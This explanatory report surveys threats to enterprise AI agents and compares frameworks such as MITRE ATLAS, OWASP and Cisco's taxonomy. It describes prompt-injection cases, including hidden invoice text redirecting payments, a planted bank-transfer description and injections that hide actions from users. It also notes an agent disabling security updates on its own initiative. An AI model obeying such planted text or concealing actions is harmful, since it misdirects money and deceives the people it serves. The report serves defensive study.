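# Security threats to enterprise AI agents: how frameworks classify them and what evidence supports each category

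## How an enterprise agent works and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, data and often a memory to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. Companies now use agents for tasks such as sorting email, answering customers, looking up records and preparing payments. Government agencies, standards bodies and researchers have published frameworks that sort the threats to agents into categories, chiefly hostile inputs, supply chain weaknesses, risks from agents interacting with one another, and attacks delivered through images or sound. The evidence for these categories is uneven. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and noted that a threat can appear in a survey or framework even if no one has systematically tested it on a working agent.

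### The loop

For example, an accounts agent might handle supplier invoices that arrive by email. It reads each invoice, checks it against a database of suppliers and purchase orders, and asks a second agent to pay it. Only the second agent has access to the bank.

A manager asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week. The software around the model puts this goal into the model's input, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools the agent may call. The model writes a plan or just the next step, such as opening the newest message in the invoices mailbox. The software carries out that step and adds the email to the model's input. The email contains an invoice for €8,400 from a printing firm, so the model writes a tool call to look the firm up in the database. The software runs the query and adds the result to the input. The amounts match,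 so the model writes a request to the payment agent. When the confirmation arrives, the agent stores a note in memory, perhaps that the printing firm has a new bank account, and moves on to the next email.

The model only produces text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a similar description of agents, in which software acts on the model's output and returns the result to the model as further input. Everything the agent touches therefore reaches the model as text, and whoever wrote any of that text has a chance to influence the next step.

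For the database lookup, the agent needs an agreed way to find and call a tool. One widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A program called an MCP server offers data, prompt templates and tools. To call a tool, the agent's side sends the server a request with the tool's name and inputs. In the July 2026 version, each request is self-contained and names the program that sent it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The MCP specification warns that the standard opens "arbitrary data access and code execution paths".

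### Five trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The accounts agent has at least five trust boundaries.

The first point of attack is the user. Employees differ in what they are allowed to order, but the agent may act on its own permissions without checking theirs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written in 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. In the same way, a junior clerk could get the accounts agent to make a rush payment.

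An attacker can also reach the model through the document. Anyone who has the invoices address can send text to the model, and no one at the company needs to open the message first.

The tool boundary is easier to overlook because companies tend to think of their own databases as safe, even though these can contain text written by outsiders. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the security firm Blue41, describe a test of this weakness in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. They sent €0.02 to a customer of the bank Bunq, with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it fetched the record as ordinary data, and the planted instructions could make it show the customer a convincing phishing message. Blue41 sells protection against such attacks, and no criminal was involved, but the same mechanism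 applies directly to agents that read supplier records, since a supplier's trading name or delivery note is also text from an outsider, even when it is stored on a company server.

The fourth boundary is with component suppliers, where an attacker can reach the agent without sending the company an invoice or other document. The company probably wrote little of what it is running. Its developers assembled the agent from models, training data, software packages, tools, skills (packaged instructions for a particular job) and registries, which together form its AI supply chain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list some ways in, including malicious tools published under names close to legitimate ones and tools that load new packages while they run. NIST notes that an attacker can also offer a ready-trained model with hidden behaviour that can survive further training by the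 buyer.

Finally, an attacker can reach an agent through another agent. Two or more agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks or share memory make up a multi-agent system. Some systems have a supervisor that assigns work, some are groups of peers, and some rearrange themselves as they run. The accounts agent and the payment agent form a short chain. The payment agent receives a request with a name, an amount and an account number, but not the email, so it can't see any hostile text that produced the request. Baek and colleagues observe that a handover like this lets a bad instruction pass downstream, though it also gives the designer a natural place to put a check.

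Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory or knowledge base so that it affects later tasks. If the note about the printing firm's new bank account is false, for example, the agent will still read it as its own record next month, when the email that caused it is long gone.

### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

A clerk would know who wrote a line in an invoice telling her to skip the approval limit, but a language model receives the manager's goal, the developer's rules and the invoice as one continuous stream of text and predicts what comes next. NIST traces many of the weaknesses in language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

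Older software had a similar flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the user's text so that the database never reads the text as a command. NIST draws the comparison with language models, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), he argues that a fix can enforce the difference between commands and data in a database because the database handles them differently, while a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no such difference to enforce.

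Both sides blame the mixing of data with instructions, and David C disputes only the hope of a similar cure. He seems to be right, at least for the remedies he discusses. Detecting suspicious text, training the model to favour real instructions and marking which passages are data all make a successful attack less likely, but none of them enforces a separation between data and instructions inside the model.

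Developers already label each passage with its source, such as user or tool, and train models to give some sources more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity and found that models identify a passage's source largely by how the text sounds, even when its label gives a different source. Most of the models they tested still ignored a plain hidden command nearly every time. But a model's separation of instructions from documents is a learned tendency, and an attacker can search for wording that defeats it.

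Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the instructions to the model, as when an employee falsely claims authority to get past the approval limit. It is indirect if the attacker hides them in material the model reads, as when a supplier buries a command in an invoice. A jailbreak is input that makes a model break its own safety rules. It usually comes from the user, as when someone at the company talks the accounts agent into forging a rival's invoice. The two terms overlap a good deal in use. NIST, for example, classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct attack but also describes a jailbreak as something an attacker might inject.

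An attacker can deliver a cross-modal attack in an image, audio or video, or split it across several types of input. An accounts agent that can process suppliers' scans and voice messages is also exposed to these attacks.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

A model without tools can make errors only in the text it produces. Granados describes the usual arrangement, in which the model suggests steps and a person carries them out by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. In that arrangement, a hostile invoice might cause the model to write a false summary, which a clerk might or might not catch. Once the model can use the database and message the payment agent, it can act on the invoice without the clerk.

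The result is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. For example, the sender of an invoice can't log in to the company's bank, but can write to the accounts agent, which can ask for a payment. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and he estimates the potential damage by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

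The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every recorded action.

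Finance departments traditionally guard against fraud by splitting powers, so that the person who enters a supplier is not the one who releases the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can combine in one identity the powers that such controls have kept separate for decades. In this example, the accounts agent leaves payment to a second agent, but that helps only if the second agent checks something for itself, such as whether the account number matches one that a person has confirmed by telephone.

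David C relays a design rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the accounts agent could summarise the invoice while reading a stranger's email but could not request payment, even though it was built to do so.

Criminals already target this workflow. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails in which the sender posed as companies' chief executives and pressed accounts payable staff to pay nearly $50,000, using a fabricated invoice and a forwarded email thread. On 22 October 2026, the email security firm Sublime Security saw invoice fraud aimed at email agents as well as people. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the messages showed financial controllers an invoice for around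 $88,000 and contained hidden text instructing any email agent to forward the message to an accounts payable address. When Sublime tested several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it.

### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. Baek and colleagues found the term applied to producing forbidden text, choosing a malicious tool, leaking information, manipulating another agent and altering an outside system. In AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking and travel tools, a program checks whether the attacker's task was completed. In another experiment, which intercepted messages between agents, an attack succeeded if the agents changed their answers on a multiple-choice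 test in the way the attacker wanted. The success rates from these two studies are therefore barely comparable.

Baek and colleagues therefore propose separating three levels. Suppose a tester sends the accounts agent 100 invoices, each with a planted instruction to use a new bank account (the numbers here are invented). In 40 cases, the model's answer gives the new account as the correct one. This is model compromise, which requires only a change in the response. In 15 of those 40, the agent also asks the payment agent to pay into the new account. This is agent compromise, a change in the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action. A later check stops 12 of those payments, and the money moves in the other 3. Only those 3 are system impact, a verifiable unauthorised change in the world. The tester could truthfully report a success rate of 40, 15 or 3 per cent, depending on the level measured.

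Even the lowest figure may leave a persistent attacker likely to succeed. If each invoice had an independent 3 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 50 would have about a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that fails once will often fail again, but the success rate per determined attacker can still be much higher than the rate per attempt.

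The levels also overlap in one case. If the planted text leads the agent to save the false account number in memory and no payment follows, the attack counts as agent compromise because the agent's state has changed. But Baek and colleagues count a persistent unauthorised change as system impact, and a false supplier record that will misdirect next month's payment seems to be one. Researchers studying memory attacks therefore need to state which level they mean.

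### What each kind of evidence can show

In a laboratory experiment, the tester controls the model, the tools and the hostile text, so they can show that the text caused the wrong payment and which change would have prevented it. But the result is specific to that set-up. Baek and colleagues note that the same prompts and model can produce different runs when memory, tool responses or the other agents differ. An experiment also can't measure how often anyone tries the attack.

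A case report can show that a real system, with its actual permissions, was open to attack, or that someone attacked it. Blue41 demonstrated a weakness in a live product, while Sublime Security observed criminals attempting an attack, which doesn't establish whether any agent followed their instructions. Many case reports come from companies that sell defenses, but these companies don't always exaggerate the danger. Sublime, for example, has described prompt injection against mailbox agents as mostly proof of concept, and expected to see little of it in the wild until such agents became common.

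Incident counts can show which kinds of failure people notice and report, and whether reports are rising, but they rarely include how many agents were in use. Twenty false payments would be a high rate among a hundred accounts agents and a low one among a million. A count can also rise just because more companies have started to look. Literature reviews show where researchers have worked, so a threat with few studies may be minor or just expensive to test. Surveys record what people have adopted, what worries them and what they believe has happened to them, so a finance director can report a false payment only if someone at the company found it.

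## How the main frameworks sort the threats

Anyone who counts attacks on AI agents, or reviews the research on them, first has to decide how to group them. Companies can choose from at least six published frameworks, and nearly all of them put the same attack under a different heading. Some group attacks by what the attacker wants or does, others by the kind of risk a company faces. One gives each threat four separate labels instead of a single heading.

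### By what the attacker wants and does

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) at the networking company Cisco sort attacks by motive into 19 objectives, such as goal hijacking, data privacy violations and model theft. The next two levels are 40 techniques, which are methods of attack, and 112 subtechniques, which are variants of those methods. A fourth level, procedures, would hold the exact scripts and encodings attackers use, but the team left it empty because these change too fast to catalogue.

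The number on a label gives its place in the tree. AISubtech-3.1.2, for example, is the second variant of the first technique under objective 3 (impersonation). It covers an attacker who poses as a trusted agent or tool. In the team's example, the attacker registers a tool with the same name as a company's database query tool but a higher priority. When agents try to look up a record, they connect to the attacker's version, which can copy the data or change the query.

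Two other lists map to these labels. One has 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol. Three mislead the model into making harmful tool calls, three use a malicious tool to replace or imitate a trusted one, four expose files, internal services or secrets, and four run hidden code. The other list has 22 supply chain threats. Seven involve traps inside model files, five involve tampering with training data or model weights, and five involve compromised packages and registries. The last group, harm at runtime, is said to have five, but the text names six.

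Cisco's framework sorts threats by attacker objective, but it applies this principle loosely. Chang and colleagues define objectives as the attacker's ultimate goals, and stealing a model fits that definition. But the list also includes "jailbreak" and "supply chain compromise", which are ways of achieving other goals, and objective 19, "multi-modal / cross-modal risks", which is about the form of the input. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are types of harmful output, such as profanity and animal abuse, so a company worried about its accounts agent has considerably fewer than 112 to work through.

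MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sorts attacks by stage in *ATLAS* (2026). The framework follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Its top level lists tactics, which are the things an attacker tries to do on the way through a system. The July 2026 release has 16, including reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, privilege escalation, exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and impact. Each tactic is divided into techniques, so an analyst can record a break-in as a series of steps.

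ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique, using a scale that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced in September 2025. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in a study, "demonstrated" that testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in an actual incident. None of the other frameworks grades its entries this way.

In July 2026 MITRE split its entry on poisoned tools into three. In the first, tool-description poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in the tool description an agent reads (demonstrated). In the second, the tool's code does something extra, as when an email tool sends the message but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient (realized). In the third, a malicious tool returns hostile content after the agent calls it (feasible). The distinction can matter for defense because a filter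 that looks for suspicious text might catch a poisoned description or response, but it can't catch the extra recipient, since the model never reads an instruction to add one. MITRE has a separate entry for an uncompromised tool that fetches a hostile record. The Bunq test, in which a customer's transaction history contained a stranger's instructions, belongs in that entry.

The grades are sometimes hard to reconcile with the entries. MITRE grades phishing with deepfakes as only "feasible", yet its description cites a reported fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Perhaps MITRE counts only incidents in which the victim was an AI system, but it grades ordinary phishing, which also targets people, as "realized". A grade can also go out of date quickly. In the July release, indirect prompt injection is "demonstrated", but three months later Sublime Security saw criminals hide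 instructions for email agents in fake invoices.

NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2, 2025 edition) comes from older academic research on attacks against machine learning. It separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, and classifies attacks by when they happen in the model's life and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. For generative systems, the attacker's aims are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private information or enable misuse.

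For a company, the most useful part of NIST's classification is probably what the attacker controls. An attack that requires changing the training data is a different concern from one that requires only an invoice and an email address. But NIST's basic unit is the model, and although it discusses agents, it has no detailed categories for what happens when one agent hands work to another. Chang and colleagues also point out that NIST doesn't present its terms as exhaustive.

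### By the risk to the company

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the ten worst security flaws in web applications, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its codes run from ASI01 to ASI10:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
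7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

A separate OWASP list, updated in 2026, covers the language model as a component of an application. It overlaps with the agent list because attackers often hijack an agent's goal through prompt injection against the model.

OWASP's ten entries include both attacks and their consequences. Memory poisoning is something an attacker does, while a cascading failure can follow from most of the other nine. This matters less than it would in a taxonomy, because OWASP wrote the list to direct attention, not to place every attack in exactly one category. It does cause problems when someone uses the list to count attacks.

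The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance sort risks into five broad groups in their May 2026 guidance. Privilege risks arise when an agent can do more than its job requires, or when someone steals its identity. Design and configuration risks come from poor decisions about how to build the system and set its permissions. In the guidance's example of this second group, the owner of an agent that sorts customer support tickets adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can keep using the old approvals, then move to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

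Behaviour risks cover agents that act in harmful or unexpected ways, either because someone has manipulated them or because of how they pursue their goals. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes several agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept as true, and a malicious or badly configured tool later makes things worse. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an action.

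Some of these failures don't require an attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent whose job is to keep a system running and which disables security updates because they require a reboot. The system misses the updates just as it would if an attacker had disabled them, but ATLAS has no natural place for this failure because its techniques describe what adversaries do.

The five groups are better for assigning responsibility than for planning a test. For threat modelling, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point readers to up-to-date taxonomies such as OWASP's work and ATLAS.

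### Four labels for each threat

Baek and colleagues, who work at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, object to any scheme that sorts by one property at a time. An attack can enter an agent in one place, corrupt something in another and do its damage in a third. Their September 2026 survey therefore describes each threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

Each letter stands for a set of labels, so a threat can have several of each kind:

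- **S, the affected surface**, is the part of the system that the attack corrupts. The options are goal and state, reasoning and planning, memory and knowledge, action and tools, policy and logic, infrastructure, supply chain, and governance and oversight.
- **B, the boundary**, is where hostile information or authority enters or spreads. It may lie between an agent and a person, another agent, a tool or service, or the wider environment. Infrastructure, supply chain and governance have boundaries of their own.
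- **P, the violated property**, is what the attack breaks. The list adds goal integrity, state and knowledge integrity, action and authorisation integrity, trust between parties, oversight, and physical safety to the usual confidentiality and availability.
- **A, the architecture**, is the arrangement of agents on which researchers have tested the threat. It may be a single agent, a supervisor with workers, a pipeline, a group of peers or a network that changes as it runs. A further label covers multi-agent systems whose arrangement the survey couldn't classify.

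The survey applies these labels to 32 families of threat. For example, poisoning a memory that several agents share affects memory and knowledge, crosses the boundary between agents, and violates the integrity of their knowledge.

Three experiments in the survey, AgentDojo, AiTM and MAMA, show why threats need to be sorted by both surface and boundary. Sorting by surface alone would group AgentDojo with AiTM because both corrupt an agent's reasoning, even though the hostile text arrives through a tool's output in AgentDojo and through a message from another agent in AiTM. MAMA also concerns messages between agents, so sorting by boundary alone would group it with AiTM, even though MAMA measures leaked personal data and AiTM measures changed behaviour.

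The architecture label is unusual because it records where someone has run an experiment, not where an attack is possible. Baek and colleagues warn that a missing label doesn't mean an arrangement is safe. They also warn that a family's labels summarise several studies, so a single attack may not have all of them. The labels have no order, so the survey can record that an attack involved two boundaries but not which one it crossed first.

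### One invoice under every framework

Suppose the accounts agent from the previous section receives an invoice as a scanned image. The image contains an instruction, in pale grey print that a clerk would miss, to pay into a new bank account and treat the change as confirmed. The agent follows the instruction and asks the payment agent to pay €8,400 into the attacker's account. The payment agent does so without seeing the image.

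| Framework | Where the attack goes | What stands out | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, for Cisco | Image-text injection (1.4.1) and multi-agent indirect injection (1.2.3), both under goal hijacking; abuse of delegated authority (14.2) | The image and the handover | The theft of money |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Prompt infiltration (T0093), prompt obfuscation (T0068), indirect or triggered injection (T0051), tool invocation (T0053) | The steps, with a grade for each | The message between agents |
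| NIST | Indirect prompt injection on a deployed system, violating integrity | What the attacker has to control | The second agent |
| OWASP | Goal hijack (ASI01), then privilege abuse (ASI03) and perhaps inter-agent communication (ASI07) | Where to start | The image |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Behaviour, privilege, structural and accountability risks | Which teams have work to do | The image and the steps |
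| Baek and colleagues | Reasoning and action surfaces; environment and agent–agent boundaries; goal, trust and authorisation integrity | The entry point and the handover, separately from the damage | The order of events |

Cisco's labels fit the mechanics of the attack well, since there is a subtechnique for text in an image. But the attacker wants money, and none of the 19 objectives is theft from the company. "Goal hijacking" describes what happens to the agent rather than what the attacker wants, and financial harm appears in the framework only as a type of harmful content. The invoice also doesn't fit objective 19, cross-modal risks, because the techniques there cover inputs that contradict each other and payloads split across several inputs, while this instruction is entirely within one image.

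ATLAS describes the first half of the attack almost exactly. Its entry for prompt infiltration mentions malicious instructions in images and invoices that a system ingests, and its entry for obfuscation covers text in the same colour as its background and instructions hidden in an image's pixels. If the email's arrival starts the agent without a user's request, ATLAS classifies the injection as "triggered". ATLAS grades all of these entries "demonstrated".

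ATLAS covers the handover to the payment agent less well. An analyst could treat the payment agent as a tool and use the entry for tool invocation. ATLAS also has an entry for a prompt that copies itself into a model's output and so spreads to other models, but here the payment agent receives only the result of the hidden instruction, an account number in an ordinary-looking request. A company that worked through the ATLAS entries would have a good list of things to test at the mailbox but very little for the handover, where checking the account number against a confirmed one would stop the payment.

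In OWASP's list, ASI03 is a better second heading for this attack than ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, because the payment agent used its authority on behalf of someone who had none. The attack does involve a message between two agents, but the real accounts agent sent it and nobody altered it on the way. Encrypting and signing messages between agents would therefore not prevent the €8,400 loss.

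NIST's categories mainly show how little the attacker needs. Control over one document is enough, without access to the model, its training data or the company's network. The label "integrity violation" is also accurate but not very informative, because it would apply equally if the agent had only written a wrong summary that a clerk threw away. In the previous section's terms, the label doesn't separate model compromise from system impact.

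The Five Eyes guidance puts this one payment in at least four groups. Prompt injection is a behaviour risk, the payment agent's unquestioning trust is a structural risk, and its freedom to pay any account is a privilege risk. There is also an accountability risk if nobody can reconstruct what happened. The guidance gives the example of a group of agents that approve payments, with fragmented logs that hide the source of an error. These groups are a sensible way to divide repairs among an identity team, system designers and auditors, but they are unsuitable for counting incidents because one theft could appear four times.

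The four-part labels come closest to describing the whole attack, though a labeller still has to make choices. An emailed invoice comes from the environment, but the agent may open it with a mailbox tool, so the boundary could also be the one between agent and tool. A bigger problem is that the labels don't record the order in which an attack crosses boundaries. If a compromised agent persuaded the accounts agent to send other companies a malicious invoice, the attack would run in the opposite direction but could have the same two boundary labels.

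The architecture labels can also mislead, because a missing label doesn't mean that researchers haven't tested that architecture. The accounts agent and the payment agent form a pipeline, which has no label in the survey's row for threats that spread between agents. The labels in that row cover only groups of peers, changing networks and systems that couldn't be classified. But the survey's table of experiments includes a study that spread reasoning errors through several arrangements, including pipelines.

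### Whether Cisco's framework covers more

Chang and colleagues describe their Cisco framework as the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date. They support this with a table comparing frameworks on seven dimensions, including content safety, supply chain, multi-modal threats, and multi-agent systems and tools. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven. ATLAS, NIST, OWASP and the guidelines of AI companies get a combined three out of 28.

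The team graded its own work and its rivals', and gave no clear rule for separating "partial" from "yes". At least one grade seems inconsistent with the team's explanation. NIST's taxonomy gets "yes" for covering the whole life cycle of an AI system, but in the accompanying discussion the team criticizes it for putting less emphasis on managing that life cycle.

The marks for ATLAS are the easiest to check because MITRE dates its entries. Cisco's table has "no" for ATLAS under multi-agent systems and tools, but the "no" for tools was wrong when Cisco published it. Fourteen ATLAS techniques and subtechniques about agents were created on 30 September 2025, more than two months before Cisco's report came out. The security firm Zenity, which worked on them with MITRE, gives the same number. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing data through its tools.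 MITRE added more that autumn, including the prompt infiltration entry in October and, in November, one on destroying data through an agent's tools.

The mark is closer to fair for messages between agents. In the July 2026 release, entries T0080 to T0115 include most of the agent techniques, and none of them is specifically about one agent's message to another. Separate marks for tools and for multi-agent systems would have shown more clearly where Cisco has an advantage, and that the advantage is narrower than the single mark suggests.

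Cisco also gives ATLAS a "no" for multi-modal threats, which seems too harsh. In April 2023 MITRE created an entry recommending independent sensors so that an attacker can't fool a system by manipulating just one. The current entry on obfuscation mentions instructions in pixels and in the data tags of audio files, though MITRE revised it in May 2026 and the wording may be newer than Cisco's table. Cisco's categories are finer, with separate subtechniques for image, audio and video attacks.

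ATLAS already contained 26 mitigations in its September 2025 version, according to MITRE, although Chang and colleagues also criticize it for not prescribing controls. Cisco's team concedes that its own first release doesn't comprehensively include controls. ATLAS has also changed since the comparison was made, and it now has a new release every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry partners contributed more than 45 new techniques and subtechniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

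On the web page for its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, Cisco says it "co-developed" the NIST, MITRE and OWASP standards that it criticizes, so its staff presumably know them well. The page also promotes Cisco's AI security products, which gives the company a reason to want its framework to look like the complete one.

A more practical problem is that Chang and colleagues define some labels differently in the body of their report and in its appendix. AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the body but goal manipulation in the appendix, which lists multi-agent injection one level lower, under 1.1.3 and 1.2.3. Objective 2 is data theft in the body and jailbreak in the appendix. Objective 5 is system manipulation in one and persistence in the other, and AITech-7.3 also has two names.

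Suppose one tester labelled the handover in the invoice attack with the code from the body of Cisco's report, and another looked that code up in the appendix. The second would read the first one's results as a different attack. It is safer to write the name beside the number and take both from the online version, where the report directs readers for the latest labels. ATLAS has a similar error. In its June 2026 entry on using stolen session cookies, the link for cookie theft carries the number for deploying an AI agent.

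Cisco's framework is probably the broadest of these in one respect, because it puts harmful content, sensors, model files, agents and mixed media into a single tree. A company that wants one document for all of them may prefer it. But a framework can list a category without evidence that the attack works, and Cisco doesn't mark which of its 112 subtechniques anyone has carried out successfully. ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios. That is a reason to prefer it for a reader who wants to know what attackers or testers have done, although Chang and colleagues consider it a weakness.

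### Short lists and long ones

The main argument for a short ranked list is that people have limited time. A finance director may read ten entries but won't read 112. A team with two weeks before launch has to leave most threats untested, and a ranking at least gives it a defensible place to start. Chang and colleagues think OWASP's lists are too narrow and short on detail, but accept that the lists turn scattered research into accessible categories that a team can test.

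Detailed categories also create many test cases. Cisco's team recommends testing whether different jailbreak methods can produce each type of harmful content. Its five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 content types make 125 combinations, not counting tests of how the agent handles email or uses tools.

OWASP backs its agentic list with incident data, but a single ranking for all companies can't account for what a particular agent is able to do. False entries in long-term memory pose little threat to an agent without a memory, wherever they rank on the list. The accounts agent can trigger payments, so its owner might reasonably rank privilege abuse above goal hijacking.

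Long taxonomies are better for finding what different attacks have in common, because they record individual techniques rather than one broad label such as "goal hijack". MITRE (2026) investigated security incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped the behaviour onto ATLAS techniques, drew the attacks as a flow of steps and identified chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers relied. Blocking one of these may stop several attacks at once.

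Precise labels also help people repeat and share their work. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems and let testers swap in different models. The first scripts imitate prompt injection against company chatbots. Chang and colleagues want to add their labels to STIX, a machine-readable format that organisations already use to exchange threat information. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), which recommends that teams assess ATLAS, says that in its experience teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

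A long taxonomy can become a box-ticking exercise too. It also needs upkeep: a company that recorded "tool poisoning" in June 2026 would have to go back to its notes to find out which of the three July subtechniques applied. The more categories there are, the more often two careful people will choose different ones for the same event.

Most companies would do well to use a short list to decide where to look and a long one to record what they find. A team responsible for the accounts agent could start with goal hijacking and privilege abuse from OWASP's list, use ATLAS to plan its tests of the mailbox, and add its own entry for the request one agent sends to the other.

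## Experiments with hostile text

Most of the experiments that Baek and colleagues examined concern prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. Hostile text therefore has more laboratory evidence than most threats in the frameworks, but the results seem to contradict each other. In 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models resisted every injection in a browser test, while researchers at Google DeepMind got injections past every model they tested. Differences in who wrote the attacks and how many tries they had explain much of the disagreement.

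### How an injection becomes an action

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from tests at Google DeepMind. A user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The agent calls several tutoring tools, using each result in the next call. The last tool returns a booking confirmation that contains text from the tester. The agent also has health-tracking tools, which the booking doesn't need. If the attack works, the model skips the booking summary and writes a call to the tool that records vital signs, with the exact blood pressure and heart rate the tester chose.

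The attacker supplied only text, placed where the agent would find it while doing the user's task. The agent already had the tool that caused the damage.

Blunt orders to ignore all earlier instructions now fail on most strong models. Successful attacks tend to make the hostile action look like part of the job. Kurakin and colleagues found that their best attacking model was better than weaker ones at making the user's task appear to require the result of the unwanted tool call. For the accounts agent, an invoice might present the change of bank account as a check to complete before payment.

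Users may never find out that an attack took place. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

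### Fixed tests and public contests

Early test suites mostly used prewritten attacks. AgentDojo (2024) has 97 tasks in simulated workplaces and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. Its best-known attack is a message in a tool's result that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first. Agent Security Bench (ASB) (2024) was broader, testing ten injection attacks, a memory-poisoning attack and 11 defenses across 13 models. The highest average attack success rate was 84.3%.

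Such tests quickly became outdated. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's message on newer models as a baseline in *AgentLAB*. It worked 62.5% of the time on GPT-4o, 2.1% on GPT-5.1 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last figure alone does not show that the problem is over.

Public contests avoid this by letting people invent new attacks. In 2025 Zou and colleagues reported on a red-teaming competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, then ran a contest on indirect injection alone, with help from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

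Each participant controlled one passage of outside text, such as an email or a code comment, and could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply kept the attack hidden from the user.

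Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be chance. The model's family, and presumably its training, mattered more than its capability.

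One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat strong models also often worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the contest's benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the benchmark's attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can't experiment on a company's agent can therefore develop an attack on a tougher model elsewhere and expect a fair chance of success.

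Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants saw the conversation and knew which tools were available, as real attackers rarely do. But the rates are not an upper bound for skilled attackers, because they count every failed draft by every participant, including beginners. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, so an expert with the same view of the conversation could presumably succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

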